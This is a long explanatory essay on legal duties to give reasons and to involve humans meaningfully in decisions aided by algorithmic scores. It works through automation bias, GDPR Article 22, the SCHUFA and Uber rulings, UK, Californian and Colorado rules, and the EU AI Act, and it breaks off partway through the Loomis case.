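# Duties to Give Reasons for Decisions Made with Algorithmic Aid, and Whether They Secure Real Deliberation

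## What the duties require and what would count as deliberation

Governments, courts, hospitals and banks use software to help their staff make decisions about people. A program scores a benefit claim for fraud risk, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, or marks a spot on a lung scan as suspicious, and a caseworker, judge or doctor then decides what to do. The output is the score, rank, classification, recommendation or draft the program produces for a case. The decision-maker is the person legally or professionally accountable for the result. Many laws, guidelines and professional codes impose a duty to have a person make the decision and, usually, explain it.

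The duty to give reasons is much older than algorithmic decision aids. Article 41 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes it part of a right to good administration, and the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to state their grounds when they refuse many kinds of request. Mashaw (2007), in *Reasoned Administration*, finds broadly the same requirement in the European Union and the United States. The new hope is that this duty will stop people from rubber-stamping, which means approving an algorithm's output without weighing the case.

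### Four duties and one caseworker

Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office must decide whether to suspend a payment. Software has scored the claim 7 out of 10 for fraud risk, and under office guidance, any score of 7 or more counts as a recommendation to suspend. The file also holds bank statements with an odd deposit and a letter from an employer that explains the deposit.

A duty to have a person decide settles whose act the suspension is. The office would breach this duty if the software stopped the money by itself, but it arguably complies, at least with the bare version of the duty, if the caseworker clicks "approve" after two seconds. Some legal systems therefore add a test of meaningful human involvement, under which a decision counts as automated unless the person took enough part in it.

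A duty to consider requires the caseworker to take certain material into account. That material can be the output, here the score of 7, or the rest of the file, including the letter. A caseworker who reads everything except the score breaks a duty to consider the output, even if the decision is sensible. Some courts go further and require active consideration, which takes more than having the document open on the screen.

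A duty to give reasons for the decision applies whatever the caseworker decides. It differs from a duty to explain the software, though the two are easily confused. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes legal explanation, which connects the facts of the case to the rule that governs it, from causal explanation, which traces how the result came about. A claimant could receive a full account of how the program arrived at 7 and still not know why the office thinks the law lets it stop the money. The paper also argues that putting a human in the process does not, by itself, meet the duty to explain.

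Under a duty to give reasons for departing from a recommendation, only the caseworker who keeps the payment running has to write anything. The duty also depends on the office guidance, because without a threshold a score of 7 is not a recommendation that anyone could depart from. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) points out that when people must justify disagreement at length, disagreeing becomes burdensome and the output becomes the default. So a rule that appears to require thought can discourage caseworkers from keeping the payment running.

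### What reasons are for

The most obvious purpose of giving reasons is to let the claimant challenge the decision. In *Heylens*, a 1987 case about a worker's right to move freely between member states, the European Court of Justice held that people need the reasons for a refusal to judge whether it is worth going to court. The United States Supreme Court took a similar view in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a welfare case that closely resembles the caseworker's situation. The official's conclusion had to rest on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing. To show that it did, the official had to state reasons and indicate the evidence behind them, but did not have to write a full opinion. Mashaw reads this requirement as a way to keep the hearing from being a charade.

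Reasons also let a court check the decision. In *Overton Park* (1971), the American Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway route without recording why, then offered affidavits in the litigation. The Supreme Court rejected them as "post hoc" rationalisations. But under an earlier case, *United States v. Morgan* (1941), courts will not normally probe the mind of an official who gave reasons at the time, unless someone shows corruption or bad faith. So a caseworker who rubber-stamps the 7, then types three sound sentences about the bank statements, has given the court most of what it will look at.

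Whether a reason is adequate depends on the audience. Mashaw notes that "My immediate supervisor told me to do so" may satisfy the head of a bureau but is unlikely to satisfy a reviewing court. "The score was 7" looks like the same kind of reason.

The claim most relevant to rubber-stamping, though, is that having to give reasons disciplines the person who gives them. The classic source is the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's 1995 article "Giving Reasons", which Deeks (2020) quotes in *Secret Reason-Giving*. Schauer argues that where the designers of an institution expect bias, self-interest, haste or too little reflection, a duty to give reasons "may counteract some of these tendencies". Writing out reasons slows people down. The duty also drives out illegitimate reasons when they are the only plausible explanation for a result. Deeks adds that officials who imagine having to defend a choice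 are likely to weigh it more carefully beforehand.

Judges have been less cautious. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), about a man whose citizenship certificate an official had cancelled, the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada called for a stronger "culture of justification" in administration. *Early impressions from Canada v Vavilov*, a commentary, quotes the court as holding that drafting reasons "necessarily encourages" officials to examine their own thinking more carefully, which is a strong claim to make about psychology.

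The fraud score casts doubt on that claim. A caseworker can write "high risk score" in a few seconds. Schauer's filter only works when no respectable reason could explain the result, and a score of 7 always provides one, even for a caseworker who never opened the file or who took a dislike to the claimant.

Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) makes a more useful point, that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who says they are carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that they would carry one whenever rain is forecast, and giving that reason commits them, at least presumptively, to doing so next time. If the caseworker writes "suspended because the score was 7", they endorse suspending every claim that scores 7, including the ones with a letter that clears everything up. Few caseworkers would accept this if it were spelled out,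 so they would need a further reason and would have to go to the file to find it.

The Legal Realists, a school of American legal thinkers, held that judges often know at once what result they want and only then look for law to support it. Schauer thinks most lawyers accept at least a mild version of this view, that a judicial opinion justifies a result and frequently does not report how the judge reached it. Good written reasons are therefore weak evidence that anybody deliberated first. They are still some evidence, because the search for support can fail. Judges talk about a judgment that "will not write", and a judge who has this problem may decide differently.

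The remaining purpose is respect. Mashaw complains that courts treat reasons only as a means to contest and review decisions, so people with no right to a hearing or an appeal often have no right to reasons either. He draws on the philosopher John Gardner's view that being rational involves having reasons for what one does, and argues that power exercised without reasons treats a person as "a mere object". On this view, the office owes the claimant an explanation even if no appeal exists and writing the explanation does not improve any caseworker's judgment. An experiment could therefore not refute this claim, though it could refute the claim about discipline. But respect does seem to require real reasons. If the caseworker never weighed the letter, a paragraph about it is a pretence, and it is hard to see how that respects the claimant.

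People disagree about how burdensome these duties are. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in a 1972 case about a teacher's job, wrote that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist". Schauer is less sure, because a trial judge who had to explain every ruling on an objection would bring the trial to a standstill, and because each reason given limits the giver's freedom in later decisions. Marshall's point is strongest for single decisions with large stakes, and suspending a benefit has large stakes for the claimant. But an office with thousands of flagged claims would have to find the time to write reasons for them.

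### Deliberation, and why it differs from control

Deliberation means weighing the evidence in the case, the output included, so that different evidence could have led to a different decision. Four conditions make that testable:

- The person sees evidence beyond the output. The caseworker has the statements and the letter, and opens them.
- The person knows what the output means and where it fails. Does a 7 mean that 70 per cent of such claims turn out to be fraudulent, or only that this one looks riskier than most? Does the software do badly with people whose earnings are irregular?
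- The person has the time and the authority to decide otherwise.
- The person would decide differently on different evidence.

Access to evidence is a matter of degree. Jovchevski and colleagues count contrary evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise the role requires could, with proper effort, recognise it as contrary. Evidence in a database does not count if reaching it takes unreasonable work, and neither does evidence that people have no realistic time to check. Their example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in the Gaza war to produce lists of potential targets. Analysts reportedly approved some entries within seconds. If they had no realistic chance to check, Jovchevski and colleagues attribute the failing to wrongful use of the system rather than to bias in the analysts.

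Authority is harder to see than time, since a person can have it on paper and be afraid to use it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable but still preferred to use them because the tools lowered their own professional risk. More information about the tools would not remove that incentive.

It is hardest to observe whether the person would have decided differently, and a single file never shows this. Researchers can test it by planting wrong outputs, or by varying the other evidence and watching whether decisions change. Counting how often people depart from the software's recommendations is a much cruder measure. For example, the software might recommend 100 claims for suspension, 20 of them wrongly. One caseworker departs from ten recommendations, all of them wrong. Another departs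 from ten at random, on average two wrong and eight right. Both have an override rate (the share of all outputs from which they depart) of 10 per cent, but their detection rates (the share of wrong outputs that they correct) are 50 per cent and 10 per cent. The first caseworker's decisions include 10 errors, while the second's include an average of 26, six more than if every recommendation had been followed.

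The second caseworker may have agonised over every file, so deliberation needs to be separated from control, meaning whether a person's involvement makes the outcomes better. In a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, both on their own and with AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they replaced the figure they had already reached on their own with the AI's, which helped 29 times and did harm 38 times.

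A quick approval may also be right. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it reliably and significantly outperforms people on something they cannot verify at all or within a reasonable time. Human intervention might even be undesirable in such cases. A lawmaker who wants fewer wrongful suspensions wants control, and deliberation is one possible way to get it. Ben Green, for instance, starts his critique of human oversight policies from people's failure to catch bad outputs. A claimant who wants somebody to have read the letter wants deliberation itself, and has some claim to it even if the error rate does not change.

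### Automation bias, weak and strong

The best-known obstacle to deliberation is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking other available evidence. The early research comes from aviation. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, three quarters of pilots shut down the engine that was not on fire when an automated checklist wrongly recommended it, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Later work distinguished two kinds of error. The caseworker commits an error of commission by suspending an honest claim because it was wrongly scored 7, and an error of omission by approving an obvious forgery because it scored only 2.

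Jovchevski and colleagues instead distinguish two forms of automation bias by what the person did with the contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, people follow the output without looking at contrary evidence within easy reach, as when the caseworker sees the 7 and never opens the letter. In strong automation bias, people see the contrary evidence and follow the output anyway. The caseworker reads the letter, thinks the claim is probably honest, and suspends because the software is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as something like negligence and the strong form as deference, in which the person gives the system's judgement more authority than their own. The usual definition of automation bias emphasises failing to check, so it describes the weak form.

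There is plenty of evidence for the weak form, most of it old. In a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. On the simpler cases, incorrect advice raised errors of commission by 65.8 per cent compared with having no decision support, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong.

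The strong form is more contentious. Its clearest support is a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which people used another player's record to decide whether to cooperate with them in a trust game. Among those who had judged the other player very likely to let them down, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent cooperated when given advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

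A sceptic can reply that people who doubt themselves and trust the machine are being sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is well judged when it matches what the system can do, however confident the user feels. That is fair up to a point, but they then rely on hindsight when they class the pathologists' 38 harmful switches as bias and leave out the 29 helpful ones, although the same habit of mind could have produced both.

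Their loan officer is a better case. The officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy, though without much confidence, and knows that the scoring system's training data contained too few people with that kind of income. The officer still defers to the system's high-risk label, citing the system's good record. We can identify the fault before anyone learns whether the loan went bad, because the officer had a specific reason to distrust the system on this applicant and did not act on it.

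A good track record is still a reason to trust an output, and doctors trust laboratory tests on that basis. Jovchevski and colleagues object, at least where the stakes are high, to letting the record replace reasons about the case at hand. They want people to treat outputs as "defeasible inputs to deliberation", which other evidence can defeat. A duty to give reasons affects the two forms of bias unevenly. A caseworker who has to discuss the employer's letter must at least open it. But a caseworker who has read the letter, believes it and suspends anyway can also discuss it, and add that the software is usually right.

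## When the law requires a human decision, and how it defines one

A duty to give reasons can make a caseworker decide more carefully only if a caseworker is involved in the decision. An office that wants to save money may prefer to let software suspend payments by itself. In the European Union, the main obstacle to this is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Several newer laws follow its approach, and others try to fix its weaknesses.

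### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals, the explanatory text at the front of the regulation, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Suspending a benefit clearly qualifies, since it stops money the claimant is legally entitled to. Most disputes are therefore about whether a decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

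The wording suggests that the protection applies only after a claimant objects. The Court of Justice of the European Union reads it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

The ban does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

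The benefits office has no contract with the claimant, and consent from someone who needs the money to live on is hardly freely given, so the office would need a statute to automate the decision fully. Such a statute can be narrow. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the official would have had no discretion or margin of judgement. Suspending a payment on suspicion of fraud would probably fail that test, because somebody has to judge whether the suspicion is strong enough.

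A person can enter the process before or after the decision. If a caseworker takes part beforehand, the ban does not apply. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the software can decide alone, and a person looks at the case only if someone complains. A bank could then refuse a loan within milliseconds, as long as it has staff to handle objections.

Article 22 does not specify how much the caseworker must do for the decision to fall outside the ban. The EU's data protection regulators did so in guidelines that they revised in February 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the ban by "fabricating human involvement". The oversight must be meaningful and more than "a token gesture", and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. They should also consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's results without any real influence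 on them does not count as human involvement.

A caseworker who clicks "approve" after two seconds fails the test in the regulators' guidelines. Of the conditions for deliberation, the test covers authority and access to evidence beyond the algorithm's output fairly well, but it doesn't mention time. The guidelines are the regulators' interpretation of the law, which courts may follow or ignore.

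### When the score is already the decision

The guidelines assume that the decision is made at the caseworker's stage. The Court of Justice undermined that assumption on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

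The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation, the applicant could not use Article 22 against SCHUFA, which knows how the score is calculated. The lender would still be answerable for the refusal, but it usually doesn't know enough about the score to explain it.

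"Draws strongly" is a vague test, and the court set no percentage. It relied on the referring German court's finding that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. This makes something close to the override rate legal evidence, which is a bit awkward, because that measure doesn't distinguish a lender that follows a reliable score 97 per cent of the time after careful checks from one whose staff never open a file. But the court was concerned with whether the score really determines the result, and a reliable score can do that as firmly as an unreliable one.

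SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, but the Austrian courts had to consider an organisation that both produced the score and acted on it. The public employment service, the AMS, had built a model that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups with high, medium and low prospects. It planned to concentrate its more expensive support on the middle group. Counsellors could change a jobseeker's group, and the AMS presented the score as a second opinion.

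The Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the prohibition that December, reasoning that counsellors had the final say. The Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. It held that even if a counsellor formally had the last word, the score could still be an automated decision if it largely determined which group a jobseeker was put in, and therefore what support they got. It sent the case back to the lower court to examine how the score would be used in practice.

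If caseworkers at the benefits office suspend nearly every claim that scores 7 or more, a court could treat the score as the decision, even though a competent person with full authority signed each suspension. Office guidance saying that "the caseworker decides" would be a weak defence.

### Uber's reviewers

Drivers in Britain and Portugal brought the fullest court test of a human reviewer when they sued Uber for deactivating their accounts over alleged fraud. They sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious patterns. Specialists in Kraków then reviewed the case, and two had to agree before a driver permanently lost an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as human intervention.

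On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to show that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before deciding. Faulting Uber for not talking to the drivers goes further than the regulators' guidelines, which require the reviewer to consider all the relevant data but do not quite require anyone to gather more. A driver's explanation of an odd route is much like the employer's letter in the benefits file, but Uber's process never collected it.

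The ruling also shows why the burden of proof matters. Of the two sides, only Uber could have known what two people in Kraków had read or how long they took, and it lost largely because it couldn't or didn't demonstrate this.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers whom they flagged for fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The drivers lost their Uber income in the meantime. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban in Article 22, and had also broken Article 13 by telling drivers too little about the automation. The case covers incidents between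 2018 and 2022, though *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) gives 2020 as the starting year.

The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. Uber has appealed, and no court has ruled yet. Gore-Langton reports that the company calls the fine disproportionate and told Reuters that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions. The Dutch authority accepts that the violations have stopped.

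The fine adds less to the legal test than its size might suggest. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, objecting that a person should have reviewed the decisions first. On the authority's findings, then, the deactivations were fully automated, so it did not have to decide how good a review must be. A company that reads only about the fine could conclude that hiring reviewers is the cheapest precaution. The 2023 judgment is the better guide for a company that already has them.

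### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

Suppose the benefits office flags 10,000 claims a month. At two seconds each, one caseworker can approve them all in under six hours. At twenty minutes each, they take more than 3,300 hours, or about 22 people working full-time for the month. If two-second approvals were enough to take the decisions outside Article 22, few finance departments would pay for twenty-minute reviews.

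Ben Wagner, a technology policy researcher, named this problem "quasi-automation" in 2019, according to *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post about California's new employment law. Rules for purely automated decisions stop applying once somebody rubber-stamps the result, so the person changes the decision's legal status and little else. The "token gesture" test is meant to prevent this, but it works only when a regulator or court examines what the reviewer actually did, and that took the Uber drivers two rounds of litigation.

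The United Kingdom has built its whole regime on the same dividing line. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026:

- Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the organisation reached the decision by profiling.
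- Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data. Most other significant decisions no longer need to fit one of the old exceptions.
- Article 22C sets out the safeguards for significant decisions that are solely automated. The person must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

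In the EU, an organisation found to have only a nominal reviewer may have broken a ban. In the UK, it will often only have failed to provide the safeguards, so it has less to lose by admitting that the software decides. An honest organisation might automate the decision, tell people so and handle the complaints.

But an organisation that finds complaints expensive still has a reason to avoid the safeguards. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that they do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. This can seem perverse, because Article 22C gives claimants a statutory right to have a person look at their case if nobody has read it, but not if a caseworker read the file and then deferred to the score. Public authorities still have a common-law duty to make reasonable inquiries, but a private lender,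 for instance, does not.

There is still a decent argument for the British approach. Software plays some part in a huge number of decisions, and if the law attached special rights to all of them, trivial cases would crowd out serious ones. If a competent person really did weigh the evidence, the claimant already has what human intervention would provide. But the argument depends entirely on what "meaningful" means, and the statute leaves most of that to regulators, ministers and courts.

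### California's two tests

California has adopted an approach close to Europe's for businesses that handle a lot of personal data. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, lists three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, consider it alongside anything else relevant to the case, and have the power to make or change the decision on that basis. The obligations take effect on 1 January 2027.

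The Californian test is more specific than the European guidelines about understanding the output. A caseworker who does not know whether 7 means a 70 per cent chance of fraud would arguably fail it. Otherwise it shares the European weakness, because a business that satisfies the test escapes the rules altogether. For covered systems, the business must generally offer an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with exceptions, including for certain hiring tools. The rules do not cover small firms, and they would not cover the benefits office either, since California's privacy law regulates businesses.

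Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, which covers discipline and dismissal at work from 1 July 2027, on 30 September 2026. Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions, and one that relies *primarily* on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the decision. A human reviewer therefore does not take the employer outside this law, because the duty to corroborate applies when a person is involved but the decision still rests mainly on the system's output.

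To corroborate an output, the reviewer can use personnel files, managers' evaluations, samples of work, peer reviews or witness interviews. The statute also accepts "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output", where ADS stands for automated decision system. If a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because a scanner recorded long idle periods, the reviewer could open the scanner log, see the idle periods and confirm the recommendation without learning that the scanner was broken. That check would catch an arithmetical mistake but miss faulty data, the kind of error for which an employer most needs another source.

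Under the statute, the employer may not use an output for the decision if the employer cannot corroborate it or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The reviewer's conclusion is binding without a manager's agreement. But the law does not specify any training for the reviewer or a minimum time for the review, and it does not protect reviewers who often find against the system.

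The worker receives a written notice that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The notice also names a contact and explains how to request a description of the worker's own data. It does not have to explain why the reviewer agreed.

Once someone shows that an automated system was involved, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. This provision is strong, but the means of enforcing it are weak. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can act, but the civil penalty is $500 per violation, and the versions of the bill on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators dropped an earlier provision letting workers sue for damages. A large employer may well find it cheaper to pay an occasional penalty than to investigate every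 dismissal properly.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers systems whose output "materially influences" important decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The law can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

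Employers could easily avoid this by claiming that their managers look at the score but don't rely on it. Rule 6.2, which the state's Attorney General adopted in November 2026, therefore presumes that a system's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person had a material influence if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, quotes the adopted text.

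The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so, the authority to conduct the review and enough expertise in the subject. In the rule's example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but evidence of the interviews and work samples will probably rebut it. If a manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no such evidence to offer.

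This list is closer to the conditions for deliberation than anything in the other regimes, and it is the only one to include the reviewer's time. One item could backfire, because it lets the employer cite a decision "that was not consistent with the ADMT output" (ADMT is automated decision-making technology). Such a decision is some sign that the reviewer could reject the output. But the caseworker from the previous section who departed from ten recommendations at random would produce this kind of evidence as readily as the one who found ten real errors, and would leave more claimants worse off.

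Rule 6.3 also fits the statute poorly. The statutory question is whether the output affected the outcome, but the evidence the rule accepts from an employer is mostly about independent work. A conscientious manager may interview everyone, find two candidates equally good and use the score to choose between them. The output then plainly affected the outcome, but the manager also did plenty of independent work, so it's not obvious which way such a case would go. In practice, Colorado seems to use influence to find out whether anyone deliberated.

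Business groups made the opposite objection to the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, urged the Attorney General to narrow it to the statutory standard. This has some merit, since the statute requires an effect on the outcome and the rule infers one from somebody having looked at the output. The best defence of the presumption is the practical one that also applied to Uber. Only the employer can find out what else the manager read, so a job applicant who had to prove influence would almost never succeed.

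If the presumption is not rebutted, the decision falls under the law's other duties, but it is not unlawful for that reason alone. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the organisation must send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the Colorado General Assembly defined in unusual detail. A trained reviewer with authority to change the decision must consider the available relevant primary evidence, must have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits and main factors, and must "not default to the system output". Under the adopted rules that Staney quotes, the organisation has 45 days to finish the review and may not use AI to assist in it.

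But this review is only available "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with 5,000 rejected applicants could easily argue that reviewing each of them again is not. The statute also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technologies, so it may well not cover the benefits caseworker's score, even though public benefits are on its list of covered areas. On a natural reading of the text, a score that ranks claimants by need would be covered and one that flags them for suspected fraud would not, which would be an odd result.

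Nobody yet knows how the presumption will work in practice. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and the office has indicated that it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", though Crenshaw complains that this promise is not binding. Enforcement is also on hold because of a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. The suit began in April 2026 as a challenge to the law's predecessor, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Staney reports that the hold will last until two weeks after the judge rules.

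### Competent overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with the same person through product safety law. It applies strict rules to "high-risk" systems, including those that help public authorities grant, reduce or revoke benefits, so the caseworker's fraud score would plausibly qualify. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, these rules apply whether or not the software decides alone, and they exist largely because a person is usually involved.

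Article 14 requires the company that builds the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The company must also supply it in a way that lets them understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the risk of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

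Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Where a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about people, the organisation must also tell them that the system is being used. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation.

The provision on automation bias requires only that the system and its documentation make awareness of the bias possible and that the office assign a suitable person. Nobody has to show that the caseworker resisted the bias. A caseworker could complete training on automation bias and still approve forty scores that afternoon without opening a letter. Article 14 is still useful for the second condition of deliberation, knowing what the output means and where it fails. A caseworker can't work out alone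 that the model does badly with people who have irregular incomes, but the company that built it can test for this and put it in the instructions.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits, credit and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. For now, a benefits office need not follow Article 26, but it is already bound by Article 22 of the GDPR.

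### Platform workers

Uber drivers may get the clearest protection from the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. Under Article 10, a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule has no exception for contract or consent. An automatic suspension of the kind Uber used, even a temporary one, would break it.

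The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems' decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish them for doing so. This reduces the risk that staff have formal authority but are afraid to use it, a problem the other regimes mostly do not address.

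Article 11 requires a platform to give written reasons for suspending an account or refusing payment, no later than the day the decision takes effect. The duty covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports, so a platform can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise and adequately substantiated written reply within two weeks.

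The directive does not define a human decision in detail. Courts will presumably have to ask again whether the human reviewer's involvement was more than symbolic, and they can start from the Amsterdam judgment. Platforms no longer gain by passing off a nominal reviewer as a real one, because they have the same duty to give reasons in either case.

The table compares what each regime requires of the person. "None stated" means the provision sets no specific requirement, though general duties may still apply.

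| Regime | Competence | Authority | Access to other evidence | Time | Records | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the regulators' guidelines | Competence to change the decision | Authority to change the decision | All relevant data | None stated | General duty to be able to demonstrate compliance | Organisation |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | None stated | None stated | None stated; the extent of profiling counts | None stated | General duty to be able to demonstrate compliance | Organisation |
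| California privacy regulations | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Authority to make or change the decision | Any other relevant information | None stated | None stated for the review itself | No special rule |
| California SB 947 | None stated | Employer may not use an output that the reviewer finds wrong | Optional; the system's own data is enough | None stated | Written notice to the worker | Employer, once someone shows that a system was used |
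| Colorado, to rebut the presumption of influence | Expertise in the subject | Authority to conduct an independent review | Substantial information other than the output | Time reasonably necessary for the review | Three years | Organisation |
| Colorado, review on request | Training to conduct the review | Authority to approve, modify or override | Relevant, available primary evidence | 45-day limit, no minimum | Three years | No special rule |
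| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence and training | Authority, and the ability to override | None stated; the focus is on understanding the system | None stated | Logs for at least six months | No special rule |
| Platform Work Directive | Competence and training | Authority to override, with protection from retaliation | None stated | Two-week limit for the reply, no minimum | Written reasons and written reply | Platform must substantiate its reply |

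## How much weight the output may carry

Once the law requires a caseworker to make the decision, somebody still has to settle how far the score of 7 may influence it. The existing rules form a rough scale, from least weight to most:

- The output may only support a decision that has other grounds. Under a 2024 settlement with a man they had wrongly arrested, police in Detroit may not arrest anyone on the strength of a facial recognition match alone.
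- The output may be considered. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), Indiana's Supreme Court let judges use risk assessments to work out how an offender should serve a sentence, but not to set its total length.
- The output must be considered. Kentucky, for example, requires judges to consider a defendant's risk score when they decide on bail.
- The output is presumptively right. US federal law requires each state to have guidelines for calculating child support, which courts often apply with software. The resulting amount counts as correct unless the judge finds on the record that it would be unjust or inappropriate.

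Under the first rule, the caseworker must find grounds for suspension in the bank statements. Under the last, the employer's letter has to be strong enough to outweigh the score.

The two middle rules are less strict than they sound, because a duty to consider something requires attention but doesn't set its weight. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, notes that in English law the decision-maker normally chooses how much weight to give a relevant factor. A caseworker who must consider the score could therefore give it almost no weight or nearly all the weight, unless another rule sets a limit.

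### State v. Loomis

The best-known attempt to set such a limit is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which let the judge consider them at sentencing.

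The judge also received a report on Loomis that included an assessment by COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending from one to ten. It gives separate ratings for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, and it rated Loomis high risk on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

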